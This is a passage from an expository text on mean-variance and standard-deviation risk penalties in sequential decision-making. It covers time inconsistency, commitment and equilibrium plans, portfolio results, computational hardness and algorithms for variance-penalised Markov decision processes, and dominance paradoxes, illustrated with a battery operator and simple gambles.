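| Stop | €0 | €0 | €0 | 0 |
| Accept, never take the second reward | €0 or €1 | €0.50 | €0.50 | 0.5 − 0.5λ |
| Accept, always take it | €1 or €2 | €1.50 | €0.50 | 1.5 − 0.5λ |
| Accept, take it only after €0 | €1 | €1 | €0 | 1 |
| Accept, take it only after €1 | €0 or €2 | €1 | €1 | 1 − λ |

If λ is below 1, the best plan is to take the second reward whatever the first reward was. If λ is above 1, the best plan is to take it only after a first reward of €0, so the decision-maker turns down a free euro after good luck. The threshold is the same if the decision-maker can choose to take only part of the second reward.

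Now suppose the first reward turns out to be €1 and the decision-maker reconsiders. That euro is already theirs, and taking the second reward would add €1 with no uncertainty, so taking it scores 1 and leaving it scores 0. Anyone deciding afresh at this point would abandon the plan to leave it. A battery operator would be in the same position if, after an unusually good noon sale, its plan was to leave its last stored energy unsold in the evening at a known, positive price.

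Mannor and Tsitsiklis warn that a decision-maker who receives large early rewards may then seek losses. Suppose the first reward is €0 or €2 with equal probability, and at the second step the decision-maker must either collect €1 or pay €1. With λ above 1, the best plan is to collect €1 after a first reward of €0 and pay €1 after a first reward of €2, so that the total is always €1.

The best initial plan can also be abandoned later when the penalty is on variance. If the penalty is γ times half the variance, always taking the second reward scores 1.5 − γ/8, so the best plan gives up the free euro once γ is above 4. Almgren and Chriss's seller was consistent under the variance penalty only because the selling path did not depend on past gains and losses, whereas Lorenz and Almgren's rules do.

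### Two causes

The variance of a total has two parts:

variance of the total = average variance left after the news + variance of the updated expectation.

In the example, the news is the first reward. Nothing is uncertain after it, so the first part is zero under every plan. If the decision-maker always takes the second reward, the updated expectation is either €1 or €2, with a variance of 0.25. If they take it only after €0, the updated expectation is €1 in both cases, so its variance is zero. At the start, planning to earn less after good news therefore lowers the variance. Once the decision-maker has received the good news, the updated expectation is a known number, and giving up the second reward only lowers it by €1.

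Penalising standard deviation creates its own reason to abandon a plan, because a later risk adds more to the total σ once an earlier independent risk is over. This is also why the share seller sped up. Suppose a trader faces a risk with a σ of €30 this morning and can make an independent trade this afternoon with an expected profit of €30 and a σ of €40. With λ = 1, the trade scores 30 − 20 = 10 in the morning, because it raises the total σ only from €30 to €50. In the afternoon it adds its full σ and scores 30 − 40 = −10, so the trader abandons it.

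### Committing to the original plan

One response is to choose a plan at the start and follow it regardless. No other approach can do better by the starting criterion, because every other approach chooses from fewer plans. In the example, commitment guarantees €1 for any λ above 1. After a first reward of €1, however, the decision-maker would pay up to €1 to be released from the plan, so something must hold them to it, such as a contract, a fund's mandate or a trading program that nobody may override. Committed plans are also hard to compute in general.

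Another way to keep to the plan is to change the objective used later. With a variance penalty, the committed plan is also the best plan for hitting a fixed target.

1. The variance is E[W²] − (E[W])², so the objective is E[W] − (γ/2)·E[W²] + (γ/2)·(E[W])².
2. The square (E[W])² is never less than 2M·E[W] − M², and the two are equal for the best plan.
3. Put this lower bound in place of the square. Any plan that beat the best plan on the new expression would also beat it on the original one, which is impossible. The best plan therefore maximises the new expression too.
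4. Apart from a constant, the new expression is −(γ/2) times the expected value of (W − W*)², where W* = M + 1/γ.

With γ = 5, the best plan in the example always ends with €1, so the target is €1.20. After a first reward of €1, stopping misses the target by €0.20, while taking the second euro misses it by €0.80. A decision-maker aiming for €1.20 will willingly turn down the second euro. The new objective is an ordinary expected value, so Bellman's principle holds again.

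Forsyth (2020), in *Multiperiod Mean Conditional Value at Risk Asset Allocation*, uses this equivalence to answer the common objection that investors cannot carry out committed plans. His version of the target objective penalises only shortfalls. In the two-step example, the decision-maker would now take the free euro, because a total of €2 does not fall short of the €1.20 target. The two versions give the same result if the investor can trade at any moment and prices never jump, because the investor's wealth then never passes the target.

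### Choosing a plan that later selves will follow

In the 1950s, the economist Robert Strotz proposed instead that the planner look for the best plan "among those that he will actually follow". The planner treats the decision-maker at each date as a separate player in a game. A plan is an equilibrium if no player wants to change their own move, given the others' moves. If the last date is fixed, the planner can find an equilibrium by working backwards from that date.

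In the example, the later self always takes the second euro, so the starting self chooses between nothing and a gamble that pays €1 or €2, which scores 1.5 − 0.5λ. They accept if λ is below 3. An equilibrium needs no enforcement, but it gives a lower score at the start, and when λ is above 3 the decision-maker turns down a gamble that always pays at least €1. Someone with the same λ would also reject a one-off offer of €1 or €2, so the refusal does not result from the sequence of decisions. Commitment avoids the refusal only because it lets the decision-maker turn the gamble into a sure euro.

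An equilibrium may also fail to exist when there is no last date. Bayraktar, Zhang and Zhou (2018), in *Time Consistent Stopping For The Mean-Standard Deviation Problem*, give an example that amounts to an owner choosing when to sell an asset, with λ = 1. From a price of €1, the next price is €3 with a probability of 40%, or €0, €6 or €10 with a probability of 20% each. From €6, the next price is €10 with a probability of 80% or €1 with a probability of 20%. Once the price reaches €0, €3 or €10, it never changes again, so the owner's choice matters only at €1 and €6.

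| Plan | Price at which the owner wants to change it | Score for waiting there |
|---|---|---|
| Sell at €1 and at €6 | €1 | 1.02, so wait |
| Wait at €1, sell at €6 | €6 | 6.18, so wait |
| Wait at both | €1 | 0.97, so sell |
| Sell at €1, wait at €6 | €6 | 4.60, so sell |

Each change leads to the plan in the next row, and the last leads back to the first row. Tossing a coin at each price does not help, because the coin adds its own spread. If the owner can sell the asset in parts, Bayraktar and colleagues prove that an equilibrium always exists, although there may be several and none of them need be best from every starting price. They think standard deviation suits this kind of planning better than variance, because an owner who has sold half the asset then faces the same problem at half the scale.

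### Applying the penalty step by step

The third response replaces the criterion with one that satisfies Bellman's principle. The planner scores the last step as a single decision, by its expected result minus λσ, and treats that score as a certain payment. They then score each earlier step in the same way, working back to the start. In the example, the second step is worth €1 after either first reward, so the first step is again a gamble between €1 and €2, and the decision-maker again refuses it when λ is above 3.

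The next table lists the totals under each response, including the re-planner's, with the score at the start in brackets. The re-planner makes the best plan at each step and never expects to abandon it.

| λ | Commit | Re-plan at each step | Equilibrium, or penalty step by step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | €1 or €2 (1.25) | €1 or €2 (1.25) | €1 or €2 (1.25) |
| 2 | €1 (1.00) | €1 or €2 (0.50) | €1 or €2 (0.50) |
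| 4 | €1 (1.00) | €1 or €2 (−0.50) | €0 (0.00) |

At λ = 4 the re-planner accepts the gamble expecting to end with a sure €1, then takes the extra euro after a win. The plan they end up following has the worst score in the row, even though it never pays less than either of the others.

Equilibrium plans and step-by-step penalties can lead to different decisions when both steps carry risk. Suppose a venture has an expected profit of €20 and a σ of €30, and leads to an independent trade with an expected profit of €45 and a σ of €40. With λ = 1, the later self will make the trade, because it scores 45 − 40 = 5. In the equilibrium calculation, the venture and the trade together score 65 − 50 = 15, so the decision-maker goes ahead. In the step-by-step calculation, the trade counts as a payment of €5 and the venture scores 20 + 5 − 30 = −5, so the decision-maker refuses.

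The step-by-step method adds up standard deviations, as the hourly battery penalty does, so its total also depends on the length of a step. But the method is easy to compute, and the plan stays best at every later date.

In *Multiperiod Mean-Standard-Deviation Time Consistent Portfolio Selection*, Bannister, Goldys and colleagues use a related criterion for an investor who must hold risky assets. They score wealth at the end of each period by its mean minus a multiple of its standard deviation, as seen from the start of that period, and add up the expected scores. They distinguish weak consistency, under which each decision is best given the decisions that will follow it, from strong consistency, which also requires the rest of the plan to be the best of all plans for the remaining periods. Their solution is strongly consistent. It exists only if the penalty weight is above a minimum, as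 with the portfolio that has the highest floor. Their criterion counts intermediate as well as final wealth, so an investor who cares only about final wealth would be solving a different problem.

### Long-term investors

Most research on these responses concerns an investor who divides money between shares and cash and cares about wealth at a fixed future date. Let m be the expected yearly return on shares above the return on cash, s the yearly standard deviation of the share return, and r the interest rate on cash. In the equilibrium under a variance penalty, the amount in shares with T − t years left is

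x = m/(γs²) × e^(−r(T−t)).

The first factor is the best position in a single trade under a variance penalty, and working backwards shows why it reappears in every year. In the last year the investor faces a single decision, and the best amount to hold in shares does not depend on their wealth, so the last year's gain is independent of anything that happened earlier. A year earlier, the variances of the two years' gains add up and the last year's variance is a constant, so the investor solves the same single-trade problem again. The second factor appears because early gains earn interest until the final date, which makes each euro in shares both more profitable and riskier.

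Suleyman Basak and Georgy Chabakauri published this result in 2010, and Tomas Björk and Agatha Murgoci extended the approach to a general class of inconsistent problems. *Bellman type strategy for the continuous time mean-variance model* (2020) gives the same kind of formula for several shares. *Time-Consistent Asset Allocation for Risk Measures in a Lévy Market* (Fießinger and Stadje, 2023) uses a share with an expected return of 8% and a standard deviation of 20%, and cash that earns 2%. With those figures and a γ of 0.00003 per euro, the investor holds about €41,000 of shares ten years before the end and €50,000 at the end, whether their wealth is €60,000 or €6 million.

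A committed investor instead holds an amount in shares equal to m/s², here 1.5, times the gap between their wealth and the target discounted to today. With a discounted target of €150,000 and wealth of €100,000, they hold €75,000 of shares. If their wealth falls to €90,000, they raise this to €90,000, and if it rises to €120,000, they cut it to €45,000. Cutting the holding after gains is equivalent to leaving the free euro.

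For each euro of standard deviation in final wealth, the equilibrium investor expects to earn h√T euros more than cash would, where h = m/s, which is 0.3 here. The committed investor, whose solution Xun Yu Zhou and Duan Li derived in 2000, expects to earn √(e^(h²T) − 1) euros more.

| Years to the final date | Equilibrium | Committed | Advantage of commitment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | €0.30 | €0.31 | 2% |
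| 10 | €0.95 | €1.21 | 27% |
| 30 | €1.64 | €3.73 | 127% |

The consistent plan therefore does almost as well as the committed one over a year, but much worse over a working life. However, the last row overstates the advantage of commitment because it assumes that the investor can borrow without limit and keep trading when insolvent. The committed investor's wealth also cannot rise above the target but can fall without limit, and σ does not show this asymmetry.

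Forsyth compared the two approaches under more realistic conditions, for someone who saves for a pension over 30 years and cannot borrow or sell shares short. The price model was based on 90 years of market data, and risk was measured by the CVaR of final wealth W. The CVaR for the worst fraction α of cases is the maximum over W* of W* + (1/α)·E[min(W − W*, 0)]. A committed investor chooses W* once and keeps it as a target, while a consistent investor chooses it again at each later decision. Forsyth found that the fixed target gave better protection in the worst cases, and concluded that enforcing consistency brings little benefit.

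The comparison somewhat favours commitment, because it judges both plans by the distribution of final wealth as seen from the first day. Consistency restricts the choice of plan, so it can never improve the result under the first day's objective. The study shows that the restriction also makes the plan worse in the tail of the distribution, which matters even to savers who do not use that objective.

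### Letting the weight depend on wealth

Many researchers dislike the result that a rich and a poor investor should hold the same amount of shares. In 2014 Björk, Murgoci and Zhou proposed dividing the variance weight by current wealth, which makes the equilibrium holding proportional to wealth. Van Staden, Dang and Forsyth (2021), in *Practical investment consequences of the scalarization parameter formulation in dynamic mean-variance portfolio optimization*, point out that a rich investor then has a very small penalty and takes large risks. After losses the penalty becomes very large, so the investor holds few shares and is unlikely to recover. If wealth becomes negative, so does the penalty, and the investor seeks risk.

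Numerical studies have also found that this investor does better under limits, for example on borrowing. A limit only removes options, so it could not help a decision-maker who simply maximised one objective. It can help in an equilibrium because it also restrains the investor's later selves. In the two-step example with λ = 2, a rule against taking a second euro after a win would raise the starting score from 0.5 to 1. Van Staden and colleagues found several undesirable effects of the wealth-dependent weight that a constant weight did not have, although they stop short of recommending a constant weight.

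### An investor who takes no risk at all

Kronborg and Steffensen (2015), in *Inconsistent Investment and Consumption Problems*, solved the problem for an investor who penalises standard deviation, can trade continuously and cannot commit to a plan. In equilibrium, this investor takes no risk at all, even if the penalty weight varies with time and wealth.

The cause is the length of the last step. As with Pelsser's insurance premiums, shorter steps make the penalty much larger than the expected gain, so with continuous trading the last self holds no shares for any positive λ. The self before it might have accepted some risk if later risk had diluted it, as a firm's other business dilutes the risk of a new trade. But there is no later risk, so this self also holds nothing, and the same reasoning applies to each earlier self back to the start.

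The next table gives the expected gain per euro of σ over one step, with the same 6% return above cash and 20% standard deviation.

| Time between decisions | Expected gain per €1 of σ |
|---|---|
| 10 years | €0.95 |
| 1 year | €0.30 |
| 1 month | €0.087 |
| 1 trading day | €0.019 |

An investor with a penalty weight of λ = 0.5 who decides once for ten years should put as much as possible into shares, but the same investor should hold none if they reconsider every year. The shares and the penalty weight are the same in both cases, so the difference comes from the opportunity to reconsider. According to Bannister and colleagues, Kronborg and Steffensen found this all-or-nothing pattern when the investor trades at fixed intervals.

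Fießinger and Stadje also find that the investor holds no shares when the penalty is proportional to value-at-risk. If they penalise its square instead, the investor does hold shares, because the penalty on a short time step then shrinks as fast as the gain. *On Dynamic Deviation Measures and Continuous-Time Portfolio Optimisation* (2016) replaces standard deviation with measures of spread designed for sequential decisions. In equilibrium, its investor holds shares in proportions of wealth that depend only on the date. Pelsser's scaling of λ would also help, but the choice would still be all or nothing.

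### A fault in the criterion or a fact about the decision-maker

Critics of the criterion can point to the example in which two people are offered a risk-free €1, and one takes it while the other refuses only because of better luck earlier. Fießinger and Stadje write that consistency seems essential to rational decision-making, but add that recent work has found paradoxes in enforcing it on mean-variance investors.

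Part of the reason plans are later abandoned is that the criterion can rank less money above more, but they can still be abandoned after this is fixed. Monotone mean-variance preferences are a modified version that never ranks a plan above another that pays at least as much in every case. *Time-consistent portfolio selection with monotone mean-variance preferences* (2025) shows that an investor with these preferences still makes time-inconsistent plans. Under the equilibrium version of the plan, the investor holds more shares than under the ordinary criterion, and the amount again does not depend on wealth.

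Strotz treated inconsistency as a fact about people, whose preferences change with the date. Someone may prefer €110 in 31 days to €100 in 30 days, but 30 days later prefer €100 at once to €110 the next day. A model that removed this conflict would not describe such a person. *Continuous time mean-variance-utility portfolio problem and its equilibrium strategy* (2020) similarly argues that most investors care equally about every date, so a plan that is best only from the first day does not serve them. This is a claim about behaviour, which the mathematics of equilibrium cannot settle. Banks and insurers may be unable to avoid inconsistency, because regulators measure their risk by value-at-risk, which is inconsistent over time.

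Whether the original plan is abandoned depends largely on whether the spread of the total still matters halfway through. Mannor and Tsitsiklis mention a factory that deposits material on a surface and wants every component to be alike. If the first layer comes out thick, the engineer should make the next one thin and won't regret it, because customers still care about the total thickness. Applying the same rule to a battery's profits is wasteful, because after a profitable morning it can mean leaving energy unsold to keep the total down. An operator with a loan to repay has reason to take the morning's profit into account, since it can then take more risk in the afternoon, but it has no reason to leave energy unsold.

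A target for the day's profit that penalises only shortfalls gives the operator a reason to take the morning's result into account later in the day, without a reason to waste money. Forsyth reports that Cong and Oosterlee similarly match a committed plan to an investor with a fixed target, and an equilibrium plan to one with a fixed aversion to risk. Forsyth also quotes Elena Vigna, who thinks a typical pension saver would find it easier to choose a target than an abstract weight on risk. Her later work complicates the claim about equilibrium plans. Van Staden and colleagues report her finding that, of the three approaches to the mean-variance problem, only continual re-planning keeps the investor's risk preferences the same from one date to the next, so an equilibrium investor with a constant weight does not have a constant aversion to risk.

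## Computing the best policy when the total is penalised

A decision-maker who commits to a plan at the start still has to find the best one. Researchers usually model this task as a Markov decision process. At each step, the decision-maker sees the current state, chooses an action and receives a reward. The state and action determine the probability of each possible next state.

A risk-neutral planner can solve such a problem by dynamic programming, which works backwards from the last step. They find the best action for every state at that step, record what each state is then worth, and use those values to choose the best actions one step earlier. For a battery with 11 possible charge levels, three possible actions an hour and known prices, planning a day takes 24 × 11 × 3 = 792 comparisons, although there are about 280 billion sequences of 24 actions. The method works because the best action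 in a state does not depend on earlier rewards or on what the plan would do in other states.

When the penalty applies to the spread of the total, the best action after one outcome can depend on what the plan does after another. In the two-step example, the decision-maker receives €0 or €1 and can then take or leave a certain €1. Suppose the variance weight γ is 3. If the plan takes the certain €1 after a first reward of €0, it should also take it after a first reward of €1, which scores 1.125 instead of 1. If the plan leaves it after €0, it should also leave it after €1, which scores 0.125 instead of −0.5.

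### Why no fast general method is known

Mannor and Tsitsiklis proved that the problem is NP-hard, so a fast method for it would also solve thousands of other problems for which nobody knows a fast method. Their proof starts from the problem of deciding whether a list of whole numbers can be split into two groups with equal sums. For example, the list 3, 4, 5, 6 can be split this way because 3 + 6 = 4 + 5.

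They turn the puzzle into a decision problem. A coin toss either ends the process with a total of zero or sends the decision-maker through one state for each number, where the decision-maker must add or subtract that number. The total has zero variance only if the long route also ends at zero, so the added numbers must have the same sum as the subtracted ones. Anyone who could quickly find the policy with the least variance could therefore solve the puzzle quickly. A list of 50 numbers can be split in more than 500 trillion ways.

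The same construction works for a penalty on standard deviation (σ). If the long route ends with a total of x, the expected total is x/2 and σ is |x|/2. With a penalty weight λ above 1, any x other than zero gives a negative score, so the best score is zero exactly when the list can be split evenly.

The computation is difficult when rewards can be large numbers. If rewards are whole numbers between −K and K over T steps, the reward so far can take at most 2KT + 1 values, and a planner can list them all. For 24 hourly rewards between −€100 and €100, counted in cents, that is 480,001 values for each state. Mannor and Tsitsiklis use this list to compute the frontier between mean and variance to any chosen accuracy, in time that grows moderately with K and T. They left open whether an equally fast method could compute it exactly.

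Ignoring past rewards makes the plan worse, as the two-step example shows, and it also makes the problem harder to solve. Mannor and Tsitsiklis proved that finding the best policy that ignores past rewards is NP-hard even when all the rewards are small.

Randomising can also help if the decision-maker has a limit on variance. Suppose one action always gives a reward of 0, another gives a reward with mean 1 and variance 1, and the variance may not exceed 0.5. Without randomising, the decision-maker has to choose the first action. Choosing the second with probability p gives a mean of p and a variance of 2p − p², so p can be as high as about 0.29. If variance is penalised instead of limited, randomising never helps, because the variance of a mixture of two plans is at least the weighted average of their variances.

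### Turning the penalty into an ordinary expected value

The variance of the total W can be written as a minimum. For any constant c,

E[(W − c)²] = variance + (E[W] − c)²,

so the variance is the smallest value of E[(W − c)²], which occurs when c is the expected total. Maximising E[W] − (γ/2) × variance is therefore the same as choosing both a policy and a constant c to maximise

E[W − (γ/2)(W − c)²].

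For a fixed c, this is the expected value of a function of the final total, so dynamic programming works again if the state includes the rewards so far. Xia and Yu (2025), in *Mean-Variance Optimization and Algorithm for Finite-Horizon Markov Decision Processes*, track the amount still needed to reach c. Each c is a different starting amount, so a single backward calculation can cover them all.

The next table applies this to the two-step example with γ = 5.

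| c | Best plan for this c | Its value of E[W − 2.5(W − c)²] | Its expected total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Stop | 0 | €0 |
| 0.5 | Accept, take the second euro only after €0 | 0.375 | €1 |
| 1 | Accept, take the second euro only after €0 | 1 | €1 |
| 1.5 | Accept, always take the second euro | 0.875 | €1.50 |
| 2 | Accept, always take the second euro | 0.25 | €1.50 |

At c = 1, final totals of €0, €1 and €2 score −2.5, 1 and −0.5. Taking the second euro raises the score from −2.5 to 1 if the first reward was €0, but lowers it from 1 to −0.5 if the first reward was €1. Accepting, and then taking the second euro only after a first reward of €0, therefore scores 1, while stopping at the start scores −2.5. No other c gives a higher value, so this is the best committed plan.

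The fixed target that reproduces a committed plan relies on the same algebra, but its formula uses the best plan's expected total, which the planner does not know in advance. Searching over c avoids the need to know that total. *Minimizing Volatility* (2026) uses the same approach for a decision-maker who must keep adjusting an action to stay within moving limits. For each c, the best policy steers the action towards a constant target.

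Standard deviation needs one more constant. For any positive number a, the quantity a/2 + variance/(2a) is at least σ, and it equals σ when a = σ. The planner can therefore maximise

E[W − (λ/(2a))(W − c)²] − λa/2

over a, c and the policy. For a fixed a, this is the variance problem with γ = λ/a. A planner who can solve the variance problem can thus solve it for a range of weights and keep the plan with the highest expected total − λσ.

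With λ = 0.5, the best plan in the example always takes the second euro. Its expected total is €1.50 and its σ is €0.50, so the matching constants are c = 1.5 and a = 0.5. Totals of €1 and €2 then score 0.75 and 1.75, which average 1.25, equal to 1.5 − 0.5 × 0.5. With λ = 2, the best plan always ends with €1, so its σ is zero. At c = 1 the formula gives 1 − a, which approaches the plan's exact score of 1 as a shrinks, but no positive a reaches it.

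### Finding the right constant

Trying every possible c can be slow. Xia and Yu instead start with any plan, set c to its expected total, find the best plan for that c, and repeat until the plan stops changing. The score never falls from one round to the next, and the procedure always ends.

The procedure can end at the wrong plan. In the example with γ = 5, an initial c between 0.3 and 1.3 leads to the best plan. An initial c of 2 leads to the plan of always taking the second euro. That plan has an expected total of €1.50 and is also the best plan for c = 1.5, so the procedure stops there with a score of 0.875. An initial c below 0.3 leads to the plan of stopping at the start, which scores 0.

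Xia and Yu prove that their procedure finds the best plan if the actions and states vary continuously over convex ranges, and if the rewards and the next state are linear in the state and action. A battery meets these conditions if the operator fixes each trade before seeing its price and the prices in different hours are independent. If the operator sees the price first, the price is part of the state. The reward, price times quantity, is then a product of state and action, so the guarantee no longer applies.

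They tested the procedure on three problems:

- An investor with a starting wealth of 1 divides it among three risky assets and cash for four periods. From five starting values of c between 2 and 20, the procedure always reached an expected final wealth of 10.1. Such growth is possible only because the model allows unlimited borrowing. The reported score of 5.78 is slightly above the 5.66 that their exact formula gives, so one of the figures must be a little off.
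- A service desk chooses how fast to work through a queue over four periods, paying for both speed and waiting work. The procedure found the best plan from every starting value.
- A shop with room for ten items reorders stock over ten periods. When it began with four items or fewer, the procedure always found the best plan. With five or more, it sometimes stopped at another plan, although the scores were close.

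Xia and Ma (2023), in *Global Algorithms for Mean-Variance Optimization in Markov Decision Processes*, give a method that always finds the best policy for problems without an end date. It searches over c and uses each trial to rule out many policies at once. Suppose the best policy for some c has an expected reward of m. Any other policy whose expected reward is at least as close to c loses no more through the term (E[W] − c)². If that policy also had a better mean-variance score, it would have been the better policy for this c. The planner can therefore discard every other policy with an expected reward within |c − m| of c.

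This argument also works for totals over a fixed period. In the example with γ = 5, four trials cover every possible expected total from €0 to €2.

| Trial c | Expected total of the best plan | Expected totals ruled out | Score of the plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | €1 | €0.20 to €1 | 1 |
| 1.25 | €1 | €1 to €1.50 | 1 |
| 0.1 | €0 | €0 to €0.20 | 0 |
| 1.75 | €1.50 | €1.50 to €2 | 0.875 |

The best plan found in the trials, with a score of 1, must be the best overall. In the worst case, Xia and Ma's method needs one more than twice as many trials as there are policies, which would make it useless for large problems. In their test on a shop with room for four items, which has 120 policies and so a limit of 241 trials, the method needed only six. The lowest penalised cost was 4.500. An earlier procedure, which like Xia and Yu's can stop too soon, sometimes ended at 5.376 or 6.382, 19% and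 42% higher. The gap was larger for bigger shops, and a heavier variance weight created more plans at which the earlier procedure could stop.

Xia and Ma measure the variance of a single period's reward around the long-run average, rather than the spread of the total. A firm that earns €0 and €100 on alternate days has a variance of 2,500 by this measure, although its earnings are perfectly predictable.

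### Penalising the reward at each step

According to *An Alternative to Variance* (2023), reinforcement learning methods penalise the variance of either the total reward or the reward at each step. The total is harder to learn from, because its distance from the average is known only at the end. Cacciamani and colleagues note that most methods that penalise the total have to credit the whole result to the last step.

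The program can still penalise the total if the state includes the rewards so far. Moghimi, Coache and Ku (2026), in *Decoupling Time and Risk*, do this for a family of risk measures that includes mean-variance and combinations of the mean with CVaR. They learn policies for many values of the constant and choose the best from a grid. They prove that the method is optimal for a finite, known number of steps, assuming exact calculation.

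*Nonparametric Variance-Penalized Actor-Critic* (2026) aims to maximise the expected total minus β times the total's variance. But its learning rule changes the problem by subtracting β times an estimated standard deviation at each step, much like the step-by-step penalty that makes a plan depend on the length of a step. In the two-step example with β = 2.5, which corresponds to γ = 5, this rule leads to always taking the second euro. That plan scores 0.875 on the stated objective, while the best plan scores 1.

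*Risk-Averse Trust Region Optimization for Reward-Volatility Reduction* (2019) proposed penalising reward volatility, which is based on the squared differences between each step's reward and the average reward per step. Volatility can be calculated one step at a time, like an expected reward, and each update of the algorithm is guaranteed to improve the objective. Keeping volatility low also limits the variance of the total. Ma, Ma and Xia (2022), in *A unified algorithm framework for mean-variance optimization in discounted Markov decision processes*, use a similar measure that gives less weight to later steps. They argue that risk often matters throughout a process, as it does for a self-driving car. Their method replaces the average with a constant, as above, and guarantees only a locally best policy.

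Comparing every reward with one average works poorly for a battery. Suppose an operator can buy at €40 and sell at €90, with both prices certain, and counts the cash from each trade as a reward. The rewards are −€40 and €90, and each is €65 from their average of €25. The squared differences add up to 8,450 although there is no risk, so a weight of 0.006 on that sum would make the penalty larger than the €50 profit and keep the battery idle.

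Cacciamani and colleagues found the same fault in the problem of selling a large block of shares, where the seller's own price impact makes the first day's loss predictably larger than later ones. In their test, the older method never sold everything at once, even with a very high weight on risk. They instead compare each step's reward with the expected reward for that step, so the target varies over time while the weight on risk stays constant. With the targets fixed, the problem is again an ordinary one, but the planner now has to find a target for every step instead of a single constant. Their learning algorithm estimates each target as the average reward at that step.

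They also give a two-step example in which the total is always 1. The decision-maker chooses a number a, the first reward is drawn from a normal distribution with mean and standard deviation a, and the second reward is whatever brings the total to 1. A penalty on the total's variance is zero whatever a is. Under the older volatility penalty, the best choice is a = 0.25, which adds some uncertainty but makes the two rewards more equal. With a separate target for each step, the best choice is a = 0, so the rewards are certain to be 0 and then 1.

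The new penalty gave odd results when the timing of a large reward was uncertain. In one test, a program moves around a grid, losing 1 point per move for up to 35 moves. It gains 35 points at the goal and loses 35 if it hits a hazard. 8% of its moves are random. With a moderate weight on risk, the program reached the square next to the goal and then wasted two moves before entering. Cacciamani and colleagues suggest that random moves often delay the program, so the expected reward at the fourth step is low and a gain of 35 counts as a large deviation. By the sixth step, most attempts can reach the goal, so the expected reward is higher and the same gain is penalised less.

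They then tried a penalty that is milder on unexpectedly high rewards, but the wasted moves remained. A version based on exponential utility removed only some of them. They expect such cases to be uncommon in finance. A battery operator waiting for a price spike could be an exception, because the hour of the spike is often uncertain.

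## Choices the penalty gets wrong, and other measures of risk

Suppose someone offers the battery operator a free lottery ticket that pays €10 with 10% probability and otherwise pays nothing. The expected value is €1 and the variance is 0.1 × 100 − 1² = 9, so the standard deviation is €3. With a penalty weight of λ = 2, accepting the ticket scores 1 − 2 × 3 = −5 and refusing it scores 0, so the operator refuses a ticket that cannot lose money.

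The main objection to the penalty has three premises:

1. If one choice pays at least as much as another whatever happens, and sometimes pays more, nobody should pick the other. Decision theorists say that the first choice dominates the second.
2. Accepting the free ticket dominates refusing it.
3. Expected profit − λσ gives refusing the higher score.

Hardly anyone disputes the first premise, and the other two can be checked by arithmetic. Defenders of the penalty have argued instead that such choices do not arise in practice, or that the penalty approximates a better criterion well enough.

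### How likely a free prize has to be

A free prize of Z euros with probability p has an expected value of pZ and a σ of Z√(p(1−p)). Its score is positive only if p is greater than λ√(p(1−p)). Squaring both sides and dividing by p gives

p > λ²/(1 + λ²).

A decision-maker using the operator therefore refuses any free prize with a probability below 1% at λ = 0.1, 20% at λ = 0.5, 50% at λ = 1 and 80% at λ = 2. The size of the prize cancels out, so at λ = 2 a 10% chance of €10 million is refused, just as a 10% chance of €10 is. The decision-maker who refused the two-step gamble at λ above 3 made the same mistake, since that gamble always paid at least €1.

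A variance penalty leads an agent to accept a chance of a small prize but refuse the same chance of a much larger one. With γ = 0.02, a 10% chance of €10 scores 1 − 0.01 × 9 = 0.91, but a 10% chance of €200 scores 20 − 0.01 × 3,600 = −16.

An operator who applies the penalty to the firm's total profit may accept the ticket, because it adds less to the σ of that total when the firm has other risks. At λ = 2, the operator accepts the €10 ticket if the firm's other profit is independent of it and has a σ above €8.75. A ticket that pays only when the rest of the business is doing well adds more to σ, so the operator may still refuse it.

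To ensure that a criterion of this kind never ranks a dominated plan above the plan that dominates it, it is enough to check that no free ticket scores below zero. If plan Y always pays at least as much as plan X, then Y is X plus a free ticket for the difference. The σ of a sum is never more than the sum of the σs, so Y's score is at least X's score plus the ticket's. *Monotonic mean-deviation risk measures* (Han, Wang and Wu, 2023) gives the exact condition, which also covers other measures of spread. The penalty must never exceed the gap between the expected profit and the worst possible profit. For a free prize, σ divided by that gap is √((1−p)/p), which grows without limit as the prize becomes rarer, so no positive λ is safe for every distribution.

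### Borch's paradox

Karl Borch argued that mean-variance rankings are absurd using a similar pair of tickets, for which *Mean-Variance and Expected Utility* gives numbers. Each ticket has two equally likely outcomes. Ticket A pays €25 or loses €5, and ticket B pays €45 or loses €5. A has a mean of €10 and a σ of €15, and B has a mean of €20 and a σ of €25. Someone who considers those two combinations equally good must be indifferent between the tickets, although B is obviously better. An operator with λ = 1 is indifferent because both tickets score −5, and an operator with a higher λ prefers A.

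Borch's formulas produce such a pair of tickets from any two different combinations of mean and σ. For an operator with weight λ, the chance of winning in Borch's tickets is λ²/(1 + λ²), the same threshold as for free prizes. Borch concluded that nobody can draw curves of equally good combinations, and that mean-variance analysis "must not be taken seriously and applied in practice". *Mean-Variance and Expected Utility* calls this conclusion too strong, because the paradox shows only that nobody can sensibly be indifferent between every pair of choices with those means and σs.

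David Baron replied to Borch in 1977 using expected utility theory, in which a decision-maker assigns a utility to each final amount and maximises the average utility. If the choices can have any distribution, mean and variance are enough to rank them only when utility is quadratic in the amount x, such as 2ax − x², which rises until x = a and then falls. Someone who is indifferent between Borch's tickets has a = 35, and values €25 and €45 equally because each is €10 from the peak. The paradox disappears if no choice can pay more than a. An electricity trader cannot use this reply, because that limit excludes the price spikes that make storage valuable.

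Haim Levy and Marshall Sarnat proposed removing all dominated choices first and applying mean and variance to the rest. This corrects the choice in both the free-ticket example and Borch's, but the error returns if the €10 ticket costs one cent. Buying it then no longer dominates refusing it, and at λ = 2 it scores 0.99 − 6 = −5.01, so the operator turns it down.

### Normally distributed profits

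The objection does not apply if all profits are normally distributed. When two distributions have different σs, the one with the larger σ is more likely to produce very bad results and very good ones, so neither dominates the other. When the σs are equal, the one with the higher mean dominates and also has the higher score for any λ.

When profits are normally distributed, expected utility can also justify the variance penalty. If the utility of an amount x is 1 − e^(−γx), the choice with the highest expected utility is the one with the highest expected profit − (γ/2) × variance. No utility function justifies a standard deviation penalty with a fixed λ in this way. With a smooth utility function, the deduction for a very small risk shrinks in proportion to σ², whereas λσ shrinks in proportion to σ.

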